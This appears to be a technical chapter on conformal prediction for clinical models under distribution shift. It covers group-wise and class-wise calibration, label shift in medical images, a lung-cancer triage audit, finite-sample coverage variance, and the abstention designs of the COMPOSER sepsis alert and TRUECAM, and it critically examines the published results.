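A group can miss its coverage target because its patients differ from the other calibration patients, or because patients of the same kind differ between the old hospitals and the new one. You et al. bound the two effects separately. Both bounds compare the share of nonconformity scores at or below a threshold.

- The pooling term, η, is the largest difference in this share, over all possible thresholds, between the group's calibration patients and all calibration patients.
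- The shift term, δ, is the largest difference between the group's calibration patients and the same group at the new hospitals.

With n calibration patients and a single threshold for everyone, expected coverage in the group differs from the target by at most

η + δ + 1/(n + 1),

plus a small allowance for tied scores. The derivation takes two steps. The threshold covers about 90% of the scores of all calibration patients, and the last term allows for rounding up the rank. Moving from all these patients to the group changes the covered share by at most η, and moving from the old hospitals to the new ones changes it by at most δ.

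Suppose the shared threshold covers 84% of the group and 91.5% of everyone else at the calibration hospitals. If the group makes up a fifth of patients, average coverage is 90%. At the new hospital, the same threshold covers only 82% of the group, 8 points below that average. Pooling accounts for 6 of those points and the shift between hospitals for 2.

Pooling hurts small groups most because the larger group has more influence on the shared threshold. In the example, the small group's coverage at the calibration hospitals is 6 points below the target, while the large group's is 1.5 points above it.

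### Mondrian calibration

Mondrian calibration addresses the problem with pooling by calibrating each group separately. The analyst sorts the calibration patients into groups, uses the usual rank rule to set a threshold for each group, and compares a new patient's scores with their group's threshold. If the patients within each group are exchangeable, every group has at least 90% coverage on average over calibration sets. This does not conflict with the impossibility of individual coverage, because the groups are few and fixed in advance.

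The pooling term then disappears from the bound, which becomes

δ + 1/(n_k + 1),

where n_k is the number of calibration patients in the group. In the example, the group's threshold would rise until it covered 90% at the calibration hospitals. At the new hospital, coverage might then be about 88%, because the shift is still there. Only outcomes from the new hospital would show how large that remaining shortfall is.

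The method's drawback is that each threshold now depends on fewer patients. If a fifth of 1,000 calibration patients belong to the group, the sample-size term rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. Chance variation between calibration sets is a bigger problem. The standard deviation of one calibrated system's long-run coverage is 0.9 points with 1,000 patients and 2.1 points with 200. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) argues that this variation matters in a clinic, which typically calibrates once and then applies the result to many patients. A group with fewer than nine calibration patients can't support a 90% threshold, so all its members receive both labels.

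Separate calibration has the better bound whenever the pooling term exceeds the added sample-size term. You et al. warn that comparing bounds does not show which method has the smaller actual error. Estimating the pooling term also requires outcomes, which the calibration hospitals have.

### Choosing the groups without outcomes

You et al. propose a rule for choosing which measurement to group patients by, but not for deciding whether to group them at all. The rule needs no outcome data. Using a separate sample of hospitals, the analyst computes how often each measurement is missing at each hospital, picks the one with the largest difference between the highest and lowest rates, and splits patients by whether they have that measurement. A measurement is eligible only if it is missing in 10% to 90% of the sample's records, with at least 100 records in each group. On the eICU data, the rule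 chose urine output in half of the test runs and the day's highest bicarbonate value in the other half.

Forming the groups without using outcomes leaves the calibration data untouched, so the guarantee for each group remains valid under exchangeability. The groups also stay the same when the hospital updates its model. But missing rates don't measure the pooling term or the shift term. A measurement could be missing from 10% of records at one hospital and 80% at another for reasons unrelated to how well the model predicts.

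The table gives results from the longer version of the study. Each figure is how many percentage points coverage is from 90% in whichever of the two chosen groups is further off. For MIMIC-IV, the new sites are care units within the same hospital.

| Data and model | One threshold | Separate thresholds by missingness | Separate thresholds by predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
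| eICU, XGBoost | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| eICU, neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| MIMIC-IV, logistic regression | 8.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| MIMIC-IV, XGBoost | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| MIMIC-IV, neural network | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

Grouping by missingness reduced the gap in all six settings, though for XGBoost on eICU it changed the prediction sets of only 1% of patients. There, the gap shrank entirely because overcoverage fell, and the average shortfall did not improve. Weighting the calibration patients to match the new hospitals' missing rates, a simple version of the covariate-shift method, did not change the eICU gaps. These weights correct for how common each group is, but the pooling problem arises because the groups' errors differ.

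Dividing patients into three groups by predicted risk of death did better in five of the six settings, even though the table measures coverage in the missingness groups. The difference was larger when You and colleagues checked groups defined by each eligible measurement (between 83 and 106 of them in eICU). For XGBoost, the worst coverage gap was 11.8 points with one threshold, 11.6 with separate thresholds by missingness and 2.0 with thresholds by predicted risk. Setting thresholds by whether one measurement was missing therefore barely helped patients who lacked a different one. However, grouping by risk produced larger prediction sets for XGBoost and does not generally guarantee coverage for the missingness groups.

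### Averages over hospitals and over outcomes

The eICU figures average over patients from all the test hospitals, which can hide errors too. You et al. give an example with two hospitals. In the first, coverage is 80% for patients who have a certain measurement and 100% for those who lack it. In the second, these figures are swapped. If each group is the same size in both hospitals, its overall coverage is 90%, which matches the target, even though its coverage in each hospital is 10 points too high or too low.

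The benefit of grouping by missingness also shrank in the real data when You and colleagues computed the gap within each of 76 hospitals and then averaged. It fell to 0.45 points for logistic regression and 0.04 for the neural network, while for XGBoost, grouping made the gap 0.23 points worse. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero after correction for multiple comparisons. These within-hospital figures are more relevant to a doctor, who works in one hospital.

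Coverage differed most between patients who lived and patients who died. With XGBoost and separate thresholds by missingness, the prediction sets covered 97% of survivors but only 16% of deaths, while overall coverage was 89.5%. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so a method allowed to miss 10% of patients could miss nearly every death and still meet its target. Logistic regression covered 88.5% of deaths, probably because You and colleagues had trained it to give deaths more weight. Separate thresholds for each combination of risk group and outcome raised XGBoost's coverage of deaths to 91%, but the prediction sets for 64% of patients then included both survival and death. Calibrating by outcome is also a standard response to changes in disease frequency, which the next case examines.

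### Personalised calibration for brain recordings

Groups can also be made so small that each patient is compared only with similar cases. Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, tested this on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. They trained a neural network to sort short stretches of recording into six classes: three discharge patterns associated with epilepsy, eye movements, artefacts and background activity. A second, easier task was to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones.

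EEGs vary from person to person and with the recording conditions. The correct label is also uncertain, because it comes from a vote among neurologists, who often disagree.

The most successful method in the study was neighbourhood conformal prediction, which *Improving Uncertainty Quantification of Deep Classifiers via Neighborhood Conformal Prediction* (2023) introduced to make prediction sets smaller. For each new segment, it finds the calibration segments that the network represents most similarly, weights them by distance, and uses their scores to set a threshold for that segment.

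Chatterjee and colleagues first pooled all segments and divided them at random. On the six-class task with an 80% coverage target, standard conformal prediction covered 53% of segments and the neighbourhood method covered 87%. The average prediction set grew from 0.90 labels to 1.22. Weighting for covariate shift did not help, which Chatterjee and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of estimating weights from high-dimensional data.

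The 53% coverage is hard to explain. A random split makes calibration and test segments exchangeable, even if segments from the same patient resemble one another. By the rank argument, standard conformal prediction should then have covered about 80%. Differences between patients can't explain a 27-point shortfall under such a split, so the cause is more likely the implementation or how the data were actually divided.

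The comparison may also have favoured the neighbourhood method. In the code that Chatterjee and colleagues released in the open-source package PyHealth, this method adds the network's top-ranked label to any set that would otherwise be empty. The standard method's sets averaged 0.90 labels, so at least 10% of them must have been empty. If the experiment filled empty sets only for the neighbourhood method, some of the gain came from that rule and not from personalisation.

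The more realistic test kept each patient's segments together, so the test patients were new to both the network and the calibration set. Every method then fell well short of the target on the six-class task, where results varied widely between training runs. The shortfall was smaller on the normal-or-abnormal task. The neighbourhood method still produced the smallest sets, which Chatterjee and colleagues took as a sign that its thresholds were too tight for unfamiliar patients. According to the PyHealth notes, the method assumes exchangeability and does not correct for covariate shift.

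The method can run with only the new patient's unlabelled recording and a stored set of labelled segments from other people. But the large gain came from a split in which the stored segments could include other parts of the same patient's recording. To reproduce this, neurologists would have to label part of each recording before the model processed the rest. This might be feasible for a patient monitored for several days. For a first, short EEG, the clinic would have no such labels, and a neurologist who supplied them would already have done much of the work the model was meant to save.

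### Recalibrating a blood-cell classifier with local images

A hospital can collect labels from its patients as a whole more easily than from each new patient in advance. Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of local recalibration in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*. They trained three neural networks on images of single blood cells from 78 patients, 33 of whom had leukaemia, and averaged the networks' predictions. Accuracy fell from 99% to 94% when they applied the classifier to 2,000 images from Raabin-WBC, a collection of cells from healthy people photographed with different equipment.

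Mehmood and colleagues used half of the new images, with their expert labels, to set new thresholds and tested coverage on the other half. They also tested the original thresholds on all 2,000 images.

| Target | Original test images | New images, original thresholds | New images, thresholds from 1,000 local labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.2% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| 90% | 89.7% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
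| 80% | 79.7% | 79.7% | 80.4% |

With 1,000 test images, the recalibrated coverage of 94.6%, 90.2% and 80.4% is within sampling error of the targets. But the original thresholds did almost as well, and differences of 0.4 to 0.7 points are also within sampling error. The experiment therefore shows that local calibration gives correct coverage, but not that it improved coverage.

Local calibration works because it takes calibration and test images from the same collection, which restores exchangeability and makes the rank argument valid again. The new thresholds carry no guarantee for a third laboratory, and they do not make the original calibration more robust. A laboratory that changes its stain or microscope may have to label images again.

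The test of the original thresholds was also easier than it would be in practice, because a laboratory looking for leukaemia could not rule out leukaemic cells in advance. The new collection had none, so Mehmood and colleagues removed both leukaemic classes and one other from the possible answers and merged two types of neutrophil. This raises the probabilities of the remaining labels and may have offset some of the effect of the new equipment.

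Another oddity in the recalibrated results is that coverage equals the share of non-empty sets at all three targets. At the 95% target, for example, 882 images received one label, 64 received several and 54 received none, and the number of images reported as covered is 946, exactly the sum of the first two groups. Taken literally, this means that every non-empty set contained the correct label, although the classifier misidentified about 6% of the images. That is possible if every misidentified image received either an empty set or several labels, but such a clean separation would be surprising. The published figures may instead count non-empty sets, in which case true coverage would be lower.

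Labelling 1,000 images is realistic for a hospital laboratory, but it takes a fair amount of work. For the original dataset, at least two experts labelled each cell and a third settled disagreements. A hundred independent labels would keep long-run coverage within about 6 points of a 90% target in most cases, and a thousand would keep it within about 2. But cells from the same person are not independent. The study's original calibration set had 1,282 images from only about six patients, so it may not represent other patients well. A laboratory would do better to spread the same number of labels across more patients, with fewer cells from each.

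## Medical images when disease frequency changes

A hospital can keep the same microscope, stain and staff and still lose coverage if a disease becomes more common among its patients. Suppose that prediction sets for skin lesions cover 95% of benign lesions and 60% of a rare cancer. When 5% of lesions are cancers, overall coverage is

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.25%,

which is comfortably above a 90% target. If the share of cancers rises to 30%, coverage becomes

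0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 60% = 84.5%.

This is pure label shift, because lesions of each type look the same as before. Each percentage-point increase in cancer prevalence lowers average coverage by 0.35 points, and the average drops below 90% once more than one lesion in seven is cancerous. Coverage for patients with cancer stays at 60% whatever the prevalence, but at 5% prevalence there are too few of them to bring the average below the target.

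### Skin lesions and lymph-node slides

In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested this on two public datasets. HAM10K contains photographs of seven skin conditions. CAMELYON17 contains 50 microscope slides of lymph-node tissue from five clinics. They cut the slides into small square patches and classified each patch as tumour or normal. For each dataset they trained five neural networks, which reached an accuracy of 77.8% on the skin images and 97.6% on the tissue. They calibrated with 500 skin images and 1,000 tissue patches.

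On test images from the same source, coverage matched the target for both datasets. Mehrtens and colleagues then resampled the tissue test set to change the proportions of tumour and normal patches. The clinics, scanners and networks stayed the same, but coverage no longer met the target. The experiment isolates label shift well, but it gives little evidence about a 90% target because the coverage curves start at the classifier's accuracy and so include only very high targets.

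The skin images show why a change in class proportions matters. Overall coverage was on target, but the prediction sets covered common moles more often than the target and all six other classes, including melanoma, less often. As in the worked example, the common benign class raised the average.

Coverage also fell below the guaranteed level when the images changed. The networks had been trained on slides from three of the five clinics, and the shortfall appeared on slides from the other two. Recalibrating with 1,000 patches from those two clinics restored coverage. This test was probably easier than the task a hospital would face, because patches from the same few slides could appear in both the calibration set and the test set.

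### Reweighting and class-wise calibration

If a hospital knows how common each diagnosis will be, for example from recent patient records, Mehrtens and colleagues advise weighting or resampling the calibration cases to match. In the worked example, each cancer would get a weight of 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 and each benign lesion a weight of 0.70 / 0.95 = 0.74. The threshold then rises until average coverage returns to 90%. But the new sets might cover 97% of benign lesions and only 74% of cancers, which still averages 90% when 30% of cases are cancers.

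Class-wise calibration is Mondrian calibration with the true diagnoses as the groups, so each diagnosis has its own threshold. A new patient's diagnosis is unknown, so the procedure compares each candidate label's score with that label's threshold and includes the label in the prediction set if the score is at or below it. If the cases within each diagnosis are exchangeable, coverage is at least 90% for every diagnosis, and therefore overall, whatever the disease frequencies are, and the hospital doesn't need to know them.

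Small classes are a problem, as other small groups are. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) notes that they can end up with very large prediction sets, and describes a compromise that pools classes into clusters. With only two classes, such as tumour and normal, there is nothing to pool. Mehrtens and colleagues also ask whether a hospital with so many labelled images would do better using them to improve the classifier.

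### Eye disease, where the cameras changed too

Class-wise calibration protects against label shift only if each diagnosis looks the same in the new images, and in practice disease frequency and image quality often change together. In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) trained networks on photographs from one Indian hospital to grade diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale. They calibrated the networks on 366 of the hospital's photographs, then applied the calibrated networks to 455 photographs taken with a different camera at another Indian clinic. Severe disease, the fourth grade, made up about 5% of the training images and 18% of the new ones.

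With one small network and a 90% target, the standard method's coverage fell from 92.8% to 71.0%, and was 43.1% for severe disease. The changed mix of grades cannot explain the whole drop. If the original test images had the same mix as the training images, coverage under the new mix would still be about 78% even if the original 7.2% of misses were distributed across grades in the least favourable way, with every severe case a miss. Results from a third collection support this conclusion. Only 4% of its images showed severe disease, yet coverage for another network fell from 92.0% to 63.2%.

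Average coverage could be fairly close to the target even when coverage of severe cases was much lower. At the new clinic, a larger network with a 95% target covered 90.7% of all cases but only 75.0% of severe ones.

Hasan and colleagues improved coverage of severe cases by allowing only unbroken runs of grades, such as moderate to severe. Severe disease lies between two other grades, so any set that includes both neighbours must include it too. For the larger network, coverage of severe cases rose to 94.5%, while the average set grew only from 2.89 to 3.03 grades. For the small network at the 90% target, coverage of these cases rose to 71.0%, still far too low. The rule does not help with the most advanced grade because it has a neighbour on only one side.

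### Patients cleared without review

How much a missed label matters depends on what the hospital does with the prediction set. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that, with two possible labels, very different systems can have 90% coverage. One might give 80% of patients a correct single label, 10% a wrong one and 10% both labels. Another might give 90% of patients both labels and 10% a wrong single label. A hospital that acted only on single labels would be wrong one time in nine with the first system and every time with the second.

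Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, examined what happens when a hospital acts on prediction sets. The sets predict whether a patient with lung cancer will die within 24 months. The system releases the patient without human review if the set contains only "survives", flags the patient as urgent if it contains only "dies", and hands the case to a person if it contains both labels or neither. Li and colleagues count flagged patients as reviewed because they also take up a doctor's time. The dangerous error is to release a patient who dies within 24 months.

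They trained their models on 420 patients, of whom 59.8% had died within 24 months, and applied them to 123 patients from another collection, of whom 28 (22.8%) had. One model used clinical data and the other used features measured from scans. For each test they divided the 123 patients at random into three groups, so that no patient's outcome served two purposes:

- 31 patients to correct the predicted risks for the lower death rate
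- 31 patients to calibrate the thresholds
- 61 patients to count releases and reviews.

They repeated the division 200 times and averaged the results. The correction multiplies every patient's odds of death by the same factor, chosen so that the average predicted risk in the first group matches the share of that group who died. The table compares four ways of setting the thresholds, all with a 90% target.

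| Method | Reviewed, clinical model | Deaths released, clinical model | Reviewed, scan model | Deaths released, scan model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no correction | 100% | 0% | 47.8% | 41.1% |
| One threshold, corrected risks | 42.5% | 39.0% | 47.8% | 41.0% |
| Class-wise thresholds | 95.6% | 1.7% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| Label-shift method | 100% | 0% | 8.0% | 84.5% |

"Deaths released" is the share of patients who died within 24 months whom the system would have cleared without review.

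For the clinical model, the correction lowered coverage among patients who died from 100% to 61.0%, while marginal coverage barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. It also cut the number of reviews by more than half. In a typical evaluation group of 61 patients, the system would have released about 35, and about five of those died within 24 months.

As a simplified example, suppose the model puts a patient's risk of death at 50% and the threshold is 0.70. A label's score is one minus its predicted probability, so "survives" and "dies" both score 0.50. Both scores are below the threshold, so the set includes both labels and a doctor reviews the case. The correction then cuts the odds of death to a fifth, which lowers the risk to 17%, and recalibration raises the threshold to 0.75. "Survives" now scores 0.17 and stays in the set, but "dies" scores 0.83 and drops out, so the system releases the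 patient.

Recalibration does not prevent this, because all the permitted misses can fall on patients who die, as they nearly did with the intensive-care models. With a tolerated miss rate α and a death rate π, coverage among those patients can be as low as

1 − α/π = 1 − 0.10/0.228 = 56.1%.

The observed 61.0% is close to this floor. Almost every miss was a death. Missed deaths made up 8.9% of all patients (39.0% of 22.8%), and the total miss rate was 9.0%. The floor is zero for an outcome that affects one patient in ten or fewer.

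A pooled threshold can cause this failure even without the correction. With or without the correction, the scan model's pooled threshold released about 41% of the patients who died. Li and colleagues treat this model as a control because the correction made no difference to it. The label-shift method did even worse with the scan model, which they attribute to the method's assumptions about the shift.

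### Too few deaths to calibrate on

Class-wise thresholds reduced released deaths to below 2% for both models, but only by sending almost everyone to review. They also made the prevalence correction irrelevant, because the correction changes every predicted risk but keeps patients in the same order, and a class-wise threshold depends only on the order within each class.

The high review rate comes mainly from the small number of deaths. A 90% threshold for the label "dies" requires at least nine deaths in the calibration group. A calibration group of 31 patients contained an average of 7.1 deaths, and in 77% of random divisions it contained eight or fewer. With so few deaths, the label has an infinite threshold and enters every prediction set, so the system cannot release anyone.

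Li and colleagues calculate that a hospital with this death rate would need 55 calibration patients to keep the chance of such a deadlock below 10%, and 72 to keep it below 1%. If only 5% of patients died, by the same calculation it would need about 260 to keep the chance at 10%. The outcome takes two years to observe, so the death rate might change again well before a hospital that started collecting cases today could set its thresholds.

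With more calibration cases (61 patients), the deadlock almost never occurred, but the clinical model still sent 85.1% of patients to review and released 6.6% of those who died. The review rate stayed high partly because the rank rule uses the most extreme score whenever there are between nine and 18 deaths, which makes the threshold stricter than a 90% target requires. The model was also not very good (AUROC 0.69), and no threshold can safely release many patients if the model often gives low risks to people who die.

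The larger calibration group also left only 31 patients for evaluation. Even the original 61 included only about 14 deaths. If a system released none of those 14, its true release rate among patients who die could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. The pilot was therefore too small to show that a system is safe, although it could reveal an unsafe one.

The audit has other limits. The 200 divisions reuse the same 123 people, so they cannot show how results would vary between hospitals. Li and colleagues had to exclude 88 of the original 211 patients because data were missing or follow-up ended too early. No hospital used the system, so the released patients are hypothetical.

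### How much coverage varies with the calibration set

Nine deaths are enough to give a finite threshold, but it may still be far from the right one. Klaus-Rudolf Kladny and colleagues make this general objection in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (*Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 2026). Advocates of conformal prediction often present its guarantee for calibration sets of any size as a strength. Kladny and colleagues reply that the guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so it describes a hospital that recalibrates with fresh cases before each use, which they consider infeasible in practice.

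The long-run coverage of a system calibrated only once has an exact distribution, which Vladimir Vovk derived. Replace each calibration score by its percentile in the whole population, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. If the cases are independent and there are no ties, these percentiles are spread evenly over the range. The rank rule picks the k-th smallest of the n scores, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The percentile of that score is the share of future cases at or below the threshold, which is exactly the long-run coverage. The k-th smallest of n evenly distributed random numbers follows a beta distribution, so

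long-run coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

Its mean is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. When k needs no rounding, its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so its standard deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. For a 90% target, the distribution gives the following figures.

| Calibration cases | Average coverage | Standard deviation (points) | Range for the middle 90% of systems | Chance of coverage below 85% |
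|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.5% | 6.3 | 78.4% to 98.2% | 17.6% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 | 84.8% to 94.5% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 | 88.4% to 91.5% | below 0.01% |

The averages are almost identical, and the standard guarantee applies only to the average. But with 20 cases, more than one hospital in six would have coverage below 85%, and those hospitals could not detect this from their calibration data.

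Kladny and colleagues confirmed the pattern on images of nine types of colon tissue. They calibrated the same classifier many times, using sets of 10, 50 or 200 images. With 10 images, average coverage was above the target, but 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%, close to the 19.7% that the beta distribution predicts. The problem disappeared only with 200 images. Mehrtens and colleagues averaged their curves over ten calibration sets for each network, which smooths out this variation.

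For class-wise calibration, n is the number of calibration cases in the class. A lung cancer pilot with nine deaths in its calibration group would have a 23% chance of covering fewer than 85% of future deaths, even with no shift.

### What the defenders concede

Defenders of conformal prediction do not dispute this arithmetic. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) published the same distribution in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, four years before the criticism. They advised using about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%. In 2024, Jessica Hullman also objected to the idea that conformal methods can offer only an average over calibration sets.

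Their stronger reply is that a hospital can ask for a different guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to choose a stricter nominal level so that long-run coverage is at least 90% with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The beta distribution gives the rank of the calibration score to use as the threshold. With 100 calibration cases, the threshold moves from the 91st smallest score to the 96th, and average coverage rises to 95%. In the glucose example with exponential errors, this increases the half-width from 23 to about 30 mg/dL. With 1,000 cases, the required average coverage is only about 91.5%, and the interval widens by about 7%.

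The repair is impossible with 20 calibration cases, because even the largest of 20 scores has a 12% chance of lying below the population's 90th percentile. The 95% assurance requires at least 29 cases. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) builds this limit into an algorithm that returns either an adjusted level or "infeasible". *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) also adjusts the level, after finding that the standard bounds give little information about the coverage a system will actually have.

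Even on the reply's account, therefore, protection against an unlucky calibration set requires either more labelled cases or wider prediction sets. It also requires independent cases from a single population, a stronger condition than exchangeability. Many images from a few patients do not meet this condition, and a change in cameras or patients invalidates the protection just as it invalidates the original guarantee.

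Kladny and colleagues acknowledge that their criticism does not generally apply to methods whose guarantees are designed to hold with high probability for a single calibration set. Li and colleagues included one such method, risk-controlling prediction sets, in their tests on the lung cancer patients. With 31 calibration patients, all patients were sent for review under this method.

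## Sepsis and cancer systems that decline to predict

The lung cancer triage system referred a patient to a doctor whenever the prediction set did not contain exactly one label. This kind of abstention depends on calibration, which distribution shift undermines, and some of the kidney models confidently gave patients a single, incorrect diagnosis. Some designers therefore also withhold the prediction when the input looks unlike the training data.

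COMPOSER, a system that warns hospital staff of sepsis, has such a test. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, 2021) trained COMPOSER to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect it. It makes a new prediction every hour from 40 variables, such as vital signs, blood tests and age.

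### How COMPOSER's familiarity test works

1. Reduce the influence of old measurements. Yesterday's blood test counts for less than one from an hour ago, at a rate that the model learns for each variable.
2. Compress the record. A small neural network, the encoder, turns it into a list of 40 numbers, the learned representation.
3. Compare it with two trusted reference sets from the training data, one of septic cases and one of non-septic cases. Shashikumar and colleagues selected these cases by how complete the records were and how well the model predicted them.
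4. Compute a nonconformity score against each set. Add up the new record's cosine similarities to the others (1 if two representations point in the same direction, lower otherwise) and reverse the sign. A high score means an unusual record.
5. Compute a p-value for each set, which is the share of reference cases that are at least as unusual as the new one.
6. If both p-values are 0.05 or lower, return "indeterminate". Otherwise, pass the representation to another network, which estimates the risk of sepsis.

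Suppose each reference set has 1,000 cases. If 20 septic and 35 non-septic cases are at least as unusual as the new patient, the p-values are 0.02 and 0.035, and COMPOSER makes no prediction. If the non-septic count were 80 instead, its p-value would be 0.08 and COMPOSER would give the patient a risk score.

COMPOSER's nonconformity score, unlike the usual one, compares a patient with other patients, so it can detect some unfamiliar inputs but provides no guarantee about the outcome. Class-wise conformal prediction would use the same two p-values to build a prediction set of every label whose p-value exceeds 0.05. COMPOSER abstains exactly when that set would be empty. Otherwise, it uses the second network's risk score instead of the set, and that score has no coverage guarantee.

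With a cut-off of 0.05, the test rejected at least 13.6% of non-septic hours in every group of patients, including held-out patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. The cut-off would limit rejections to 5% of familiar patients if the reference sets were random samples, because new cases would then be exchangeable with them, but these sets are hand-picked.

### Results from two health systems

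The 2021 evaluation used records of 515,720 patients from UC San Diego Health and Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. The system was trained only on San Diego records. In intensive care, its AUROC was 0.953 for held-out San Diego patients and 0.925 for Emory patients. In emergency departments, it was 0.945 for San Diego and 0.938 for Emory.

Across all units, COMPOSER rejected about 20% of non-septic hours and 8% of septic hours. Rejection was more common in intensive care (25% to 28% of non-septic hours) than in emergency departments (14% to 16%). Within each type of unit, the rates differed by about three percentage points between groups, so by this test Emory's patients resembled the training data nearly as closely as San Diego's did. The published performance figures cover 4.9 million of more than 6 million hourly records, which suggests they leave out the rejected hours.

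In Emory's intensive-care units, COMPOSER raised one false alarm per 23 patient-hours, while an ordinary neural network raised one per 3.4. Shashikumar and colleagues attribute the reduction to COMPOSER's rejection of unfamiliar inputs, but the ordinary network also lacked COMPOSER's treatment of old measurements, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rejection. The reduction is also hard to reconcile with the reported precision (the share of alarms that were correct), which was 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the ordinary network. If both caught about the same number of septic cases, removing six in seven false alarms should have raised precision to about two thirds.

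### Before and after in two emergency departments

Two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER in December 2022, as an alert that nurses see when they open a patient's chart. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it.

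| Outcome | Before | Expected after, without the alert | Actual after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Moved to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

The expected figures come from a statistical model of earlier trends, adjusted for how ill the patients were and other factors. By this estimate, the alert reduced mortality by 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 fewer deaths over five months. This effect is plausible because nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately for over half of the alerts, and those patients received antibiotics sooner.

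More than half of the estimated effect comes from the model's forecast that mortality would have risen to 11.4%. Observed mortality fell by only 0.8 percentage points, well within sampling error for groups of this size. Mortality fell significantly in one department but not in the other.

The study had no random assignment and no comparison department without the alert, so other changes that winter or a general increase in attention to sepsis could explain the result. The alert could also have changed who was counted as septic, because a patient counted only if staff had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, which an alert encourages. This might have added milder cases to the second group and lowered its mortality without saving anyone. The number of septic patients did rise, from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, but the rise could be seasonal, and recorded severity was the same in both periods.

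Boussina and colleagues did not assess harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. They also did not include a version of COMPOSER without the familiarity test, so the study cannot show whether that test helped.

Later work focused on uncertain predictions instead of unfamiliar inputs. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that reads the clinical notes whenever COMPOSER's risk score is between 0.5 and 0.75, and weighs sepsis against conditions that resemble it. On 1,746 emergency visits, COMPOSER alone had a precision of 22.6%, so more than three in four alarms were false. Adding the language model raised precision to 52.9%, while the share of septic patients detected barely changed (72.9% before, 72.1% after). When the combined system ran live on 754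 visits in 2024, its precision was 58.2%, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone. These figures measure accuracy, and the effect on survival is still unknown. They do show that a system can gather more information about uncertain cases before involving a person, instead of abstaining.

### Screening slides and parts of slides in TRUECAM

TRUECAM applies the same idea to images. It is a set of additions to an existing classifier that distinguishes the two main types of non-small-cell lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on scanned tissue slides. The results below come from a preprint, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The journal version appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026.

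A scanned slide is too large for the classifier to process at once, so the software cuts it into small tiles, classifies each one and averages the results. TRUECAM changes this process in three places.

- **Uninformative regions.** Many tiles show normal tissue that gives no clue to the cancer type. TRUECAM sorts the training tiles into three clusters by their learned representations. One cluster consists mainly of adenocarcinoma, another of squamous cell carcinoma, and the third is mixed. Zhang and colleagues dropped the mixed cluster, which held two thirds of the training tiles, and retrained the classifier. On a new slide, TRUECAM ignores any tile that falls in that cluster.
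- **Unfamiliar slides.** TRUECAM takes the 200 tiles on which the classifier is most confident and averages their remaining doubt, which is one minus the probability of the likelier cancer type. If even the clearest tiles are ambiguous, it rejects the slide before making a diagnosis.
- **Uncertain diagnoses.** If the conformal prediction set contains both cancer types, the case goes to a pathologist.

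Zhang and colleagues also constrained the network to roughly preserve the distances between inputs in its representations, so that unfamiliar tiles would not look like familiar ones. Removing the mixed cluster improved accuracy in the two lung collections by about 3% and 8%, while removing the same number of tiles at random reduced it.

The lung data were 941 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas and 1,306 from a second American collection. Zhang and colleagues trained the main classifier on the first collection, where it misclassified 15.7% of patients without TRUECAM. TRUECAM cut the number of errors by 72% at a 95% coverage target and by 94% at a 99% target, so about 4% and 1% of all patients received a wrong diagnosis.

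At the 95% target, TRUECAM deferred about 15 patients and reduced the number of wrong diagnoses from 14 to fewer than four. Based on the original error rate, the test set had about 90 patients, so TRUECAM deferred roughly one in six. At a 99% target, it deferred many more. Without the tile filter, it gave about 32 of these patients a correct single diagnosis and deferred most of the others, and adding the filter did not increase that number. Newer classifiers built on large pretrained image models made fewer errors and needed fewer deferrals.

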